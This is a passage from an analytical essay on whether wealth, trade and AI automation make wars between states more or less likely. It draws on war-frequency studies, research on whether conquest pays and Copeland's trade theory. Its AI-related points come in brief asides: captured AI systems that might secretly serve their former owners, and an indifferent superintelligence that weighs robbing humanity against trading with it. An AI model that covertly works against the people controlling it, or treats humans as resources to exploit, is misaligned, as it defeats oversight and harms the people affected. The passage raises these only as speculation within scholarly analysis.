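In *The frequency of wars*, the economic historians Harrison and Wolf (2011) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They counted the pairs of countries in conflict with each other each year and found that the number had risen since 1870. According to the University of Warwick's *Wars steadily increase for over a century*, the rise averaged 2 percent a year up to 2001. The yearly average was 6 pairs between 1870 and 1913, 17 in the period of the world wars, 31 during the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s.

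They give two main reasons, the growing number of countries and the growing capacity to fight. Harrison (2012), in *Capitalism at War*, develops the second, noting that the price of destruction has been falling for centuries. Ruining a city once took an army weeks or months. In the Second World War it took a thousand bombers one night, and now a single weapon could do it in an instant. Richer economies also made it easier for governments to tax and borrow. In the First World War, France and Germany devoted about half of their output to the fighting, while the poorer Austria-Hungary and Turkey could not devote even a third. Harrison argues that the cost of war rose enormously but industrial states could bear it for years, contrary to some writers before 1914 who thought modern economies could not survive a long war. He adds that the losses from being unprepared for war rose even more.

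The meaning of the count is open to dispute. The Journalist's Resource notes that the 3,168 conflicts include displays of force as well as its use, so a threatening naval patrol can count alongside an invasion. The count also treats each pair of opposing states as a separate conflict, so the Gulf War, with 34 countries on one side, could add up to 34 conflicts. *The Supply and Demand for War* (2011) points out that a new border can turn a civil war, which the count leaves out, into a war between states.

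Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, argue that militarized disputes cannot be used to measure wars, and that wars between states have become rarer. In their reply, Harrison and Wolf defend a rise in "bilateral militarized conflicts", which is a more modest claim than a rise in wars. Both sides may be right, since they counted different things.

The number of countries has also grown since 1870, from roughly 50 to 190, which raises the number of possible pairs from about 1,225 to 17,955. The number of pairs has grown about fifteenfold and the number of conflicts only about sixfold, so the average pair's risk of conflict has probably fallen. Harrison accepts that it may have fallen slowly. This comparison overstates the decline, though, because many of the new pairs are small countries on different continents that could hardly fight each other.

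Harrison and Wolf's result is weak evidence that wealth makes states want war, but better evidence that it lets them afford more kinds of military action. The same would apply to an economy rich in robots.

### Do wars start in good times?

If wealth pays for war, wars may be more likely to break out when the economy is doing well. The economist Alec Macfie suggested this in 1938, after finding that wars between the 1850s and 1914 tended to begin when a recovery in trade was well under way, and seldom at the bottom of a slump. The historian Geoffrey Blainey later argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that prosperity makes governments optimistic about winning as well as able to pay for war. A boom could then make both sides overconfident at once, leaving no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

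Some economists believe that growth and prices rise and fall in waves of about fifty years. In *Long Cycles* (1988), the international relations scholar Joshua Goldstein compared these waves with great-power wars since 1495. He found that wars were about as common in the downswings as in the upswings, but that those in the upswings were far deadlier. His explanation was that governments can afford the biggest wars only after a long expansion has filled their treasuries.

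This evidence is fragile. It rests on only about ten such waves over five centuries, and many economists doubt that the waves exist. The waves are also dated largely by prices, which big wars push up, so a war can help create the upswing that seems to have preceded it. Obvious counterexamples include Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and Hitler's rise to power in 1933, both during the Depression. At most, the research suggests that growth may make a war larger if one breaks out. It also concerns booms of a few percent a year, which may be a poor guide to explosive growth.

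### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, or since 1953 if China counted as a great power when its troops fought the Americans in Korea. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker presented this "long peace" as part of a much older decline in violence, with trade, democracy and changing attitudes among its causes. Data on battle deaths since the Second World War partly support him. *More on the Waning of War* (Nils Petter Gleditsch, 2015) notes that these deaths have fallen both in absolute numbers and relative to population. *The Waning of War is Real* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2013) concludes that errors in the data could explain the fall only under very strong assumptions.

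War deaths have fallen, but the decline is measured from the deadliest war in history, so almost any later period would look like an improvement. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance could explain the relative calm since 1945. He examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A new war started about every two years on average, and the wars varied so widely in size that a few caused most of the deaths. When he simulated a world where neither the rate nor the spread of sizes changed, periods that calm were not unusual. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance.

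Eight decades without a great-power war prove little, because a gap that long could occur by chance. If such wars broke out at random once every 50 years on average, about 20 percent of all 81-year stretches would contain none. If they came once every 25 years, the figure would be about 4 percent. The long peace is therefore less impressive if such wars were already rare. Europe's longest previous quiet period, the 43 years from 1871 to 1914, ended in the First World War.

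The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic than Clauset. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he adjusted for the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight and found that they fought increasingly often until the end of the Cold War and less often afterwards. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they began. If he is right, the danger of a war on the scale of the Second World War remains, even if small wars have become rarer.

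Clauset's failure to detect a trend doesn't show that there is none. The data include so few huge wars that even a real change would take a long time to show up. Pinker could be right that the risk has fallen, but the record of wars alone isn't yet enough to prove it.

### What else changed after 1945

Even if a decline in war were proven, we would not know how much of it was due to wealth. As rich countries grew richer after 1945, several of them acquired nuclear weapons, more countries became democracies, and the United States became powerful enough to protect its allies and restrain them. Any of these changes could have kept the peace, and some probably depend on each other. For example, wealth may help democracies survive, and Gartzke cites several studies in which democracies were more peaceful towards each other only if they were also rich.

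Researchers have tried to rule out explanations for peace other than wealth. Chatagnier and Castelli point out that democracy can't explain why Latin America and East Asia were mostly peaceful in the later twentieth century, when many of their governments were authoritarian. They add that nuclear weapons can't explain peace between countries that have none. Cato Unbound's *Two Questions* (2011) reports that the peace researcher Andrew Mack also doubts the nuclear explanation, because nuclear powers have fought many wars.

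These are fair points about states in general, but they are weak when applied to great powers. The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, and the many wars Mack has in mind were mostly against countries without them. Statistical controls don't help much either, because they compare cases that are alike in other ways, and every rich great power since the early Cold War has had nuclear weapons or an ally with them.

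The few cases in which states had wealth without nuclear weapons, or nuclear weapons without great wealth, favor the weapons as the explanation for peace. The powers that went to war in 1914 included the richest countries in the world. In 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their shared border, but the two countries stopped short of full-scale war. Both were far poorer than the United States, and both had nuclear weapons. Supporters of the wealth explanation can reply that Europeans in 1914 were several times poorer than their descendants are today, and that one border crisis proves little. But they also need to explain why the long peace began in 1945, when the nuclear age also began and much of Europe and Asia lay in ruins.

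## Does conquest pay, and would it pay in an automated economy?

Gartzke's view that developed countries would rather buy resources than seize them belongs to an older debate about whether conquest can make a country richer. The best-known argument that it can't is *The Great Illusion* (1910), by the English journalist Norman Angell. Angell thought a modern invader gains the right to govern a rich country but not its wealth, which stays with the people who own and work it. If the invader confiscates that wealth, it ruins customers and borrowers on whom its own merchants and banks depend. The political scientist Stephen Brooks notes in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Angell stressed the links between capital markets as well as trade. Angell argued that conquest is futile, not that governments would stop attempting it, and the great powers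 went to war in 1914.

### What occupiers have taken

Later scholars who thought conquest unprofitable mostly argued instead that modern nationalism would lead a conquered people to strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupation cost more than it brought in. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested this on five cases: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that resistance depends on how ruthless the occupier is, and he attributed the small gains in Belgium and, at first, in the Ruhr to a lack of ruthlessness.

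Occupied France shows how much a ruthless occupier can take. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the Nazi authorities could spend. The charge fell to 300 million in 1941 but had risen to 500 million by 1943. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Germany also took 92 percent of France's oil, and so much of its food that French adults had to live on 1,500 calories a day. It conscripted 649,000 civilians for its factories. Together with prisoners of war, they made up about a tenth of the French labor force. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* describes the occupation payments as one of the largest recorded international transfers and estimates that they were as heavy a burden as a 16 percent cut in French consumption lasting twenty years.

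Liberman thought modern technology would make such exploitation easier. Cameras, hidden microphones and computerized records help the police more than they help rebels. Since few people in an advanced economy grow their own food, an occupier can force them to choose between working and starving.

His question was narrow. He left out the cost of the fighting and of retaliation by other states, and he accepted that conquest usually loses money once these are counted. The Times Higher Education review *Vassals can be good for you* (1996) called his answer "firm but heavily qualified". Germany extracted a fortune from France but then lost the war. Still, if occupation itself can pay, a greedy government has to be held back by the cost of winning and the fear of reprisals, so AI's effect on both matters a great deal.

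Brooks doubts that Liberman's cases are typical, because they include only countries that an invader conquered and then tried to exploit. The French army's weak resistance in 1940 may have had the same causes as France's fairly quiet occupation. Britain, which held out, would probably have been much harder to exploit if it had fallen. Brooks also disputes the only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, which may have stayed quiet only because Moscow subsidized it. One estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire as high as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year.

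### Wealth that an invader can't carry off

Brooks grants that people in an advanced country might submit to a conqueror, but argues that the conqueror would still gain little because so much of the country's wealth depends on what people know. An invader can ship grain or machine tools home. It can also take some experts, as the Soviet Union took many German scientists after 1945, but it can't usefully move a whole workforce. Advanced machinery loses much of its value without the people who know how to run it.

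New ideas would also become scarce, because they need investors who will take risks, and few people will invest under a conqueror who answers to no court or voter and may confiscate whatever succeeds. Skilled work is also harder to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer sitting still is thinking about a problem. The conqueror will therefore want to watch skilled workers more closely, which tends to make them less inventive.

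Production has also spread across borders. If a car's engine comes from one country, its body panels from another and its transmission from a third, whoever invades the third gets only a transmission factory. The conqueror could still sell transmissions, but carmakers would look for safer suppliers, since a counterattack might destroy the factory or sanctions might cut it off. Money is even harder to seize. When Iraqi forces went through the bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred out electronically.

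Companies can also buy much of what armies used to seize. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. Brooks sees this as one reason the United States had no wish to conquer Canada, though it could easily have done so.

Brooks acknowledges that these are deductions, and he doesn't think any one of them is decisive. Too few advanced countries have been conquered since 1945 to test them properly. They also apply only to the most advanced economies. A conqueror who seizes an oilfield needs few skilled workers and no inventors, and the owners can't move the reserves abroad.

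### Why would a rich state leave the oil alone?

Coe and Markowitz (2021) argue in *Crude Calculations* that older theories don't explain why powerful countries have largely stopped conquering even states whose wealth is easy to extract. Their own explanation is the would-be conqueror's productivity, which has two opposing effects. A more productive state needs fewer soldiers and weapons to win, because each does more. But each soldier and machine it sends abroad would also have produced more at home.

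We can put the idea in a simple formula. Suppose that a conquest takes *F* units of fighting. One worker with the usual equipment can supply *m* units of fighting, or can stay at home and produce goods worth *c*. The state must then send *F*/*m* workers, and the conquest costs it

*F* × *c* / *m*.

If *c* and *m* both double, the state sends half as many workers and gives up twice as much for each, so the cost stays the same. If *c* doubles while *m* rises by only half, the cost goes up by a third. The cost therefore rises only when a country's inventions improve its factories more than its army. Coe and Markowitz find that since at least 1950 most investment in innovation has gone to civilian uses. Growing productivity should therefore have made conquest less profitable.

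To test this, they estimated how much a conqueror could gain from the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf, which is among the most tempting targets. They used the costs of comparable wars to set bounds on the profit for the United States and for Iraq, a far less productive state. They found both effects, but on balance higher productivity lowered the profit, by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

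The finding fits the Gulf War, in which Iraq wanted Kuwait's oil and the United States left it to its previous owners. But two countries are a small sample, and the United States differs from Iraq in more than productivity, including in its alliances and politics. The explanation is still valuable because the restraint it describes would apply even to a government with no scruples about taking other people's oil.

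AI could weaken that restraint. Civilian and military inventions used to be fairly easy to tell apart, but software that plans deliveries can also plan an army's supply lines, and a robot that carries boxes can also carry shells. If militaries can use civilian advances directly, *m* could rise as fast as *c*, and a government that spent heavily on military AI could make *m* rise faster. The amount of fighting needed, *F*, would also rise if the target had similar technology, so this danger is greater for weakly defended countries than for the United States or China.

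### States that live off land

If what a country produces affects what it gains by conquest, countries that live off land should be more eager to take more of it. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, tested this with a new measure, covering 200 years, of how much each state depends on land rent, which is income from owning land or what lies in it. Across 160 statistical models, states that depended more on land rent were more likely to compete militarily for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. States that depend heavily on land rent have become a smaller share of all states, which could help explain why large conquests have become rare.

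The 160 models show that the result doesn't depend on one way of doing the statistics. But they all use the same historical data, so they can't rule out that some other difference between farming or oil-producing states and industrial ones explains it. A state that wants less land may also still send forces abroad. In *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) argue that states that rely less on land rent care more about securing access to distant markets. A navy built for that purpose can still end up in a war.

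Advanced economies became less interested in land as their income shifted toward skilled work and industry, but this trend may not continue in an age of AI. If machines took over the work and became cheap themselves, a larger part of income might go to whoever owned the land, minerals and energy sources that the machines need. A very advanced state could then depend on land rent as heavily as an agrarian kingdom did, and under this theory it would have the same interest in taking territory.

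### What automation would change

Some people who think about AI are more pessimistic and argue that AGI could make conquest more profitable. Today, most income comes from people's work, which is hard for a conqueror to seize. Killing or driving out the inhabitants destroys most of a country's value, and keeping them means having to control them, so trade is a better way to benefit from their work. After AGI, human work would be worth no more than the cost of running a machine that does the same job. People would live mainly on income from property, which an army can seize. The conqueror could install its own AI systems to do the work and could even keep trading with the territory. In the worst case, the inhabitants would be of no economic use to their new rulers.

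Much of Brooks's case weakens under these conditions. The conqueror's AI could run captured machinery without its old staff and generate ideas without local investors. The spread of production across countries might also reverse. Firms put factories abroad partly to find cheaper labor, and they would have less reason to if robots cost about the same everywhere. A captured country might then contain whole supply chains again. Supervision could still be a problem, though, because captured AI systems might secretly work for their former owners, and the conqueror would need a way to detect this.

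A simple hypothetical example shows how large the change could be. A country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to labor and 40 to property owners. A conqueror can take a quarter of the wages and three-quarters of the property income, a total of 45. The occupation needs 20 people for every 1,000 inhabitants. Each costs ten times what an average inhabitant produces in a year, counting equipment, transport and the work they would have done at home, so the occupation costs 20 a year. The war itself costs 600, which the conqueror could have invested at home at 5 percent to earn 30 a year. In the automated economy, labor's share falls to 10. When the occupation is automated, inexpensive machines do most of the guarding, so it needs only two people per 1,000 inhabitants.

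| Case | Taken each year | Cost of occupation | Income given up to pay for the war | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy and occupation | 45 | 20 | 30 | −5 |
| Automated economy only | 70 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Automated occupation only | 45 | 2 | 30 | 13 |
| Both automated | 70 | 2 | 30 | 38 |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each effect doesn't depend on them as long as property is easier to take than wages. Every shift of ten percentage points from labor to property adds 5 to the yearly profit, as much as withdrawing five occupiers per 1,000 inhabitants. Conquest would break even if labor's share fell to 50 percent, or if the occupation needed only 15 people per 1,000. Both changes could come long before full automation. The cheaper occupation might well come first, since governments can buy cameras and drones before machines replace most workers.

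Automation would also remove the protection people get from a conqueror's need for their labor. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines when an AI far stronger than humanity, and indifferent to it, would trade with people instead of robbing them. Even an AI that people could neither punish nor escape would leave them something if it were patient, because people it ruined would produce less for it to take later. The AI also couldn't steal output that didn't exist yet, so if people threatened to produce only enough to survive on, it might do better to pay them in advance.

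Conquered populations have often had leverage over their rulers because they could withhold their work, but this works only if the ruler wants what they would produce. People who live on the output of machines have little to withhold if anyone can use the machines. Their leverage would have to come from controlling the machines.

### Destroying, copying and building

The owners of an automated economy could try to make its machines useless to anyone else. Advanced chips are fragile, data centers need constant power and cooling, and a chip plant depends on equipment and materials from several other countries. Defenders could wreck the equipment as they retreated, or design chips that stop working without a regular signal from a safe place. In the account above, conquering a fully automated economy stops paying once the defenders can destroy or disable about 56 percent of the property.

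But the threat has to be believable. Once an invader has won, destroying the machines does nothing to save the country, and the inhabitants may depend on them for food and heat, so they may be reluctant to carry out the threat. Conquerors have relied on such reluctance before. A shutdown that happens automatically unless someone outside the country prevents it would be more convincing than a promise to destroy the machines, but it could also shut down the economy by accident.

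Software is different because a state can take it without conquering anyone. A thief who copies the file that holds a trained AI model can run as many copies as they have chips for, and the owner still has the original. Invasion is a poor way to get the file, since the defenders could delete it or send it abroad within minutes, much as Kuwait's banks sent away their cash. If most of a rival's advantage lay in software, hackers and spies would be a cheaper way to get it than an army. The invader would still have a reason to want the rival's chips to run copies on, but an advanced country can make its own.

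That leads to what seems to me the hardest problem for the case that automation makes conquest profitable.

 

Instead of spending money on conquest, a state could invest it at home. Chatagnier and Castelli used this comparison to explain why industrial states fight less, and abundance would strengthen the case against conquest. In the account above, the war costs 600, and a fully automated conquest brings in 68 a year after the cost of occupation. That account assumed that investment at home earns 5 percent. At that rate, the 600 would have earned 30 a year, so conquest leaves the state 38 a year better off. In an economy that grows explosively, investment might earn 30 percent. The 600 would then have earned 180 a year, so conquest would leave the state 112 a year worse off.

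This is a larger version of the effect Coe and Markowitz describe, in which a state gives up more by sending resources to war when those resources can produce more at home. For conquest to pay at a 30 percent return, automation would have to cut the cost of winning by about 62 percent, from 600 to below 227. That could happen against a weak opponent but is much less likely against one with its own robots. No plausible saving would make up for the damage from nuclear retaliation.

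A country can get more machines by building them instead of conquering another country, but it can't get more land that way. Suppose the conquered country's property income includes 20 in land rent, and the conqueror takes 15 of that. Income from captured machines stays roughly flat unless someone invests in more of them, but land rent could grow with the economy that uses the land. If rent and investments both grew by 30 percent a year, each year's rent would be worth as much in present terms as the first year's, and it would take forty years of rent to repay a war that cost 600. Few governments plan that far ahead. A poorly defended country with the same land might cost only 60 to conquer, and its rent would repay the war in four years. At those costs, the United States and China would have no economic reason to invade each other, but they might both want the same weaker country, and neither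 could safely assume that the other wouldn't take it.

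## Would trade still hold rival powers back?

A state that attacks a trading partner usually loses some of the trade between them. The accounts of conquest above omit this loss, but a large loss could deter a government that would otherwise profit from war. The lost trade is part of the opportunity cost of war, which is the income and trade a state gives up by fighting. Scholars call two states economically interdependent when both would lose heavily if trade and investment between them stopped.

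### How trade could prevent a war

The oldest argument, which Angell shared, is that countries that go to war lose the benefits of trading with each other. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises's version, in which a tailor who goes to war with the baker has to bake his own bread. If each side also lost trade worth 5 in a war, the bargaining range in the earlier example would widen from 40–60 to 35–65.

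Dependence is often one-sided, though. Suppose only state A would lose from an end to trade, and it would lose 10. A would then accept as little as 30 to avoid war, and B may raise its demands because it knows this. If B misjudges and demands 75, A will still fight. Gartzke and Lupu (2012) report in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the political scientist James Morrow raised this objection. Trade can make one state more cautious and its rival bolder, and the two effects may cancel out.

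Trade and investment can also help states judge whether a rival's threats are serious. When a government threatens war, investors sell its bonds and move their money abroad. If the government sticks to its threat despite these losses, its rival learns that it is probably serious, since a bluffer would have backed down. Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argue that open financial markets therefore let states show resolve without sending troops. That would ease the problem of private information, but an enormously rich state might barely feel the losses, so sticking to its threat would be weaker evidence that it was serious.

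A third argument is that exporters, importers and banks benefit from peace and will press their governments to keep it. Their influence is easy to overrate. In 1914, business interests opposed war in every country that was about to fight, but the few men who decided whether to go to war ignored them.

All three arguments assume that war interrupts trade, but it often does so only partly. In *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg finds that the two sides in most great-power wars since 1854 kept up some trade. At the start of the First World War, Britain let its firms sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany because it expected the war to end before Germany could turn them into weapons. It later licensed imports of German needles that its textile industry needed. Governments usually cut such trade only when a war drags on or threatens their survival. The prospect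 of lost trade should therefore deter long wars more than the short, limited ones that governments are readier to risk. But computing power would probably be among the first things they cut off, since an army can use it the same day.

### Do trading partners fight less?

In a study of the years 1950 to 1985, the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries were less likely to fight if the trade between them was large relative to their output. Katherine Barbieri, who studied 1870 to 1938, found that closer trading partners fought more. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. If a country's trade equals 10 percent of its output and half of that trade is with one neighbor, its dependence on the neighbor is 5 percent relative to output but 50 percent as a share of total trade, which was Barbieri's starting point. Measuring trade relative to output better suits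 the argument that the cost of lost trade deters war, because it is closer to the income the country would lose.

Geography also complicates the comparison, because neighbors trade more with each other and have more to quarrel about. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, note that Barbieri's tests did not account for distance. The expectation of war may also reduce trade, since firms avoid countries they expect their government to fight. Gartzke and Lupu cite a study by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny that found better evidence for conflict reducing trade than for trade reducing conflict. Another team, which allowed for geography and for links between disputes, found no relationship between trade and conflict.

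Gartzke's "capitalist peace" theory treats trade as only one of several economic factors, along with development, open financial markets and coordinated monetary policy. In his view, these give states fewer reasons to disagree and a peaceful way to get resources, and they help governments foresee how damaging a fight would be. If he is right, two rich states that invested in each other could stay at peace even if they traded few goods.

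Martin and colleagues offer a different reason for the mixed results. A country that trades more with a rival has more to lose from war with it, but trade with other countries makes the rival easier to replace as a trading partner. They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, counting threatening displays of force as well as fighting. A conflict at first cut trade between the two opponents by more than a third, and recovery took about 17 years. Their trade with other countries hardly fell. The table shows the estimated yearly chance of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart.

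| Level of trade | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| As it was in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalization thus raised the risk of conflict between near neighbors by about a fifth, although trade between a typical pair of them had grown much faster than their trade with others. Trade with other countries raised the risk in nearly every test. Trade between the pair lowered it less consistently, which the researchers attribute partly to poor trade data for countries in conflict.

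Both effects almost vanish for countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, so the estimates provide little direct evidence about the United States and China. The theory behind them is more relevant. A country at war with one neighbor can buy elsewhere, but a war that splits the world into blocs would cut it off from many suppliers at once. Martin and colleagues therefore expect globalization to make world wars less likely even as it makes local ones more likely. A war between the United States and China could easily be a world war.

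*Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024) makes a related argument about East Asia, where it says there has been no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. It cites the region's dense economic ties as one major reason, but acknowledges that it is hard to prove what would have happened without them. Nuclear weapons and American alliances are obvious alternative explanations.

### The trade that leaders expect

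Most of these studies measure how much states trade now. In *When Trade Leads to War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in the future. His 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, gives the example of a state that can produce 100 by itself and 110 if it trades. To trade, it gives up some industries and relies on foreign suppliers. If those suppliers then cut it off, it can produce only 85.

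If the state thinks trade will last with probability *q*, it can expect to produce

110*q* + 85(1 − *q*),

which is more than 100 only if *q* is above 60 percent. A state that expects trade to last has good reason to keep the peace. A state that expects to lose its suppliers may think about seizing what it needs while it still can. The same amount of trade could therefore restrain one government and alarm another.

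Copeland's main example is Japan, which built its industry on imported raw materials. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States increasingly closed their markets to outsiders. Japan responded by tightening control over its neighbors, which gave the Western powers a reason to restrict Japan's supplies further. The United States imposed an oil embargo in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

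Reviewers of Copeland's book in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, found its idea sensible but doubted parts of the evidence. Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and, according to Responsible Statecraft, found that interdependence played a moderate to strong role in 30 of them. Benjamin Fordham objected that this leaves out long stretches of calm, such as relations between Britain and the United States after their Venezuelan crisis of 1895–96, so the book cannot show how often trade kept the peace. Fordham also regards the theory as a better version of the old argument about the cost of war, because a state that fights gives up future trade. That seems right, and it makes the two theories easier to combine than Copeland suggests.

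Patrick Shea pointed out that the fall to 85 need not last, because a state can rebuild its missing industries and return to 100. Japan could not replace foreign oil in time. But if robots could build most kinds of factory within months, a cutoff would be much less frightening.

### Did trade fail in 1914?

Before the First World War, trade equaled 38 percent of national output in Germany, 52 percent in Britain and 54 percent in France, and much of it was among the three. Germany still fought the other two for four years, and many scholars consider this the clearest evidence against the belief that trade prevents war.

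Gartzke and Lupu disagree. They point out that trade tied some European powers together more closely than others. Britain, France and Germany traded heavily with one another, and Russia was closely tied to them. In 1913, Germany accounted for 45 percent of Russia's trade, and Russia for 13 percent of Germany's. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states traded little among themselves. Between 1871 and 1913, the well-connected powers generally settled their crises peacefully, while crises among the others often ended in war. The war of 1914 also began in the less connected part of Europe, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. It spread because Germany had committed itself to supporting Austria-Hungary, and Russia to supporting Serbia.

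This explains where the war began better than why it grew. Germany and Russia chose their alliances and honored them even though each was about to lose a major trading partner. The Balkan states also had other reasons to fight, including disputes over territory left by the retreating Ottoman Empire. Gartzke and Lupu accept that so few cases cannot prove that trade restrained anyone, but their evidence does show that one war is a poor test of whether trade makes war less likely.

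Copeland's theory suggests instead that Germany doubted its trade would last. Responsible Statecraft describes pessimism about trade as one source of German fears of encirclement. Germany and Russia had been raising tariffs against each other, and Germany had come to depend on imported food. In *free trade and war*, branko2f7 summarizes the historian Avner Offer's account of how British planners meant to exploit that dependence. Between 1905 and 1914 they drew up schemes that ranged from a naval blockade to a landing in northern Germany. The plans stayed secret until the 1960s, so German leaders were not reacting to their details, but the danger was clear from a map and Germany's import figures.

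On either account, two powers that avoid fighting over their own disputes can still go to war over a third party's. The United States and China might go to war over Taiwan or an American ally, however much they valued their trade with each other.

### Would AI deepen trade or replace it?

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman think automation could remove whatever restraint trade places on rival powers. In one scenario from their 2025 paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power reduces the need for imported energy. Some governments choose to make things at home even when importing would be cheaper. Each state comes to regard the others as expendable and assumes that they see it the same way. Diplomacy through trade loses its force, and states increase their preparations for war, which raises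 tensions further. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

A standard formula from trade economics shows how much such a change could matter. Let *h* be the share of its spending that a country devotes to goods made at home. Let *e* be the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and home goods when their relative prices change. If all trade stops, the country loses a share of its real income equal to

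1 − *h*<sup>1/*e*</sup>.

Economists often use a trade elasticity of about 4. A lower figure better fits the first months after a cutoff, before buyers have found substitutes. With an elasticity of 1, the loss equals the share of spending that went to imports before the cutoff.

| Share of spending on home goods | Income lost with an elasticity of 4 | Income lost with an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
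| 70% | 8.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 2% |

At an elasticity of 4, a country that went from buying 90 percent of its goods at home to buying 98 percent would lose about 0.5 percent of its income if all trade ended, down from about 2.6 percent. The loss from ending trade with a single rival would usually be smaller. If people value wealth logarithmically, as in Drexler's argument above, they care about the percentage of income they lose, even though 0.5 percent of income in a world a thousand times richer would buy far more than 2.6 percent buys today.

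Even a loss of this size could affect bargaining. In the model of Martin and colleagues, if two states are identical, the chance that they settle a dispute is proportional to (*x*/(1 − *x*))², where *x* is the share of income that each would lose by fighting. If war would cost each state 10 percent of its income, including 2.6 percent from lost trade, the two might settle 90 percent of their disputes. If the trade loss then fell to 0.5 percent of income, they would settle only about 54 percent. These starting figures are invented, and how steeply the rate falls depends on the model's assumptions about what each side knows. Where both sides expect nuclear ruin, lost trade would add little to the damage they expect.

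In other forecasts, AI increases trade. Andersson Lipcsey (2023), in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, reviewed early research and found that innovation in AI was most common in the industries that trade most. One study in the review found that better machine translation could raise international trade on eBay by 10.9 percent. Andersson Lipcsey also expects AI to bring some production back to rich countries, which would reduce trade. The World Trade Organization is more optimistic. Its *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, but world output by only 12 to 13 percent. Countries would then buy a larger share of their goods from abroad.

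These forecasts may conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different stages of automation. Software that translates, handles customs forms and finds suppliers makes trading cheaper while countries still differ in what they make well. Robots that can make almost anything anywhere would remove many of those differences. For now the AI boom is adding to trade, because the United States and China are importing so much equipment for it. Trade could therefore grow for some years before it shrinks.

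If countries came to make much the same things, they might also arm more. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, two countries claim the same resource, such as land, water or oil. Each first spends part of its holdings on arms, and then they fight or settle. War destroys some of the resource and ends their trade, but the winner takes what remains and can spend less on arms afterward. A settlement allows trade, but the countries must arm and bargain again in the next period. Even a country that gains from trade may therefore choose war to reduce the cost of staying armed, which Powell stressed.

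If war is destructive enough, peace holds in this model even when the gains from trade are negligible, and trade affects only whether peace is possible without arms. If war is only moderately destructive, trade can determine whether peace holds. Countries whose goods differ enough stay at peace whatever their relative size. Countries with similar goods stay at peace only if they are armed and one is much larger than the other. Countries of equal size spend more on arms against each other, so each would save more by winning a war.

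The model covers two countries and two periods, and it leaves out allies and misjudgment. Even so, it suggests that the end of trade would not make a nuclear war attractive to the United States and China, though they might lose a chance to reduce their arsenals. The risk is greater with a war that both expect to stay limited, because the two countries are close to equals and automation would make their goods more alike. More trade would not always help. In a 2022 paper, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and a co-author found that the smaller country can gain relatively more from trade and spend so much of the gain on arms that the larger one would rather not trade.

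### When dependence becomes a weapon

The formula above treats lost imports as ordinary goods that a country can replace at some cost. A few goods are much harder to replace, and the most important of these for AI are advanced chips. They are a large part of a country's compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI. A state could make nearly everything else at home and still depend on foreign chips. It would then have little ordinary trade to lose by fighting, but good reason to fear that its chip supply would be cut off.

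Copeland compared China's position in 2022 to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, with chips in place of oil. China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. That June, a prominent Chinese economist said that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland urged the American government to assure China that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

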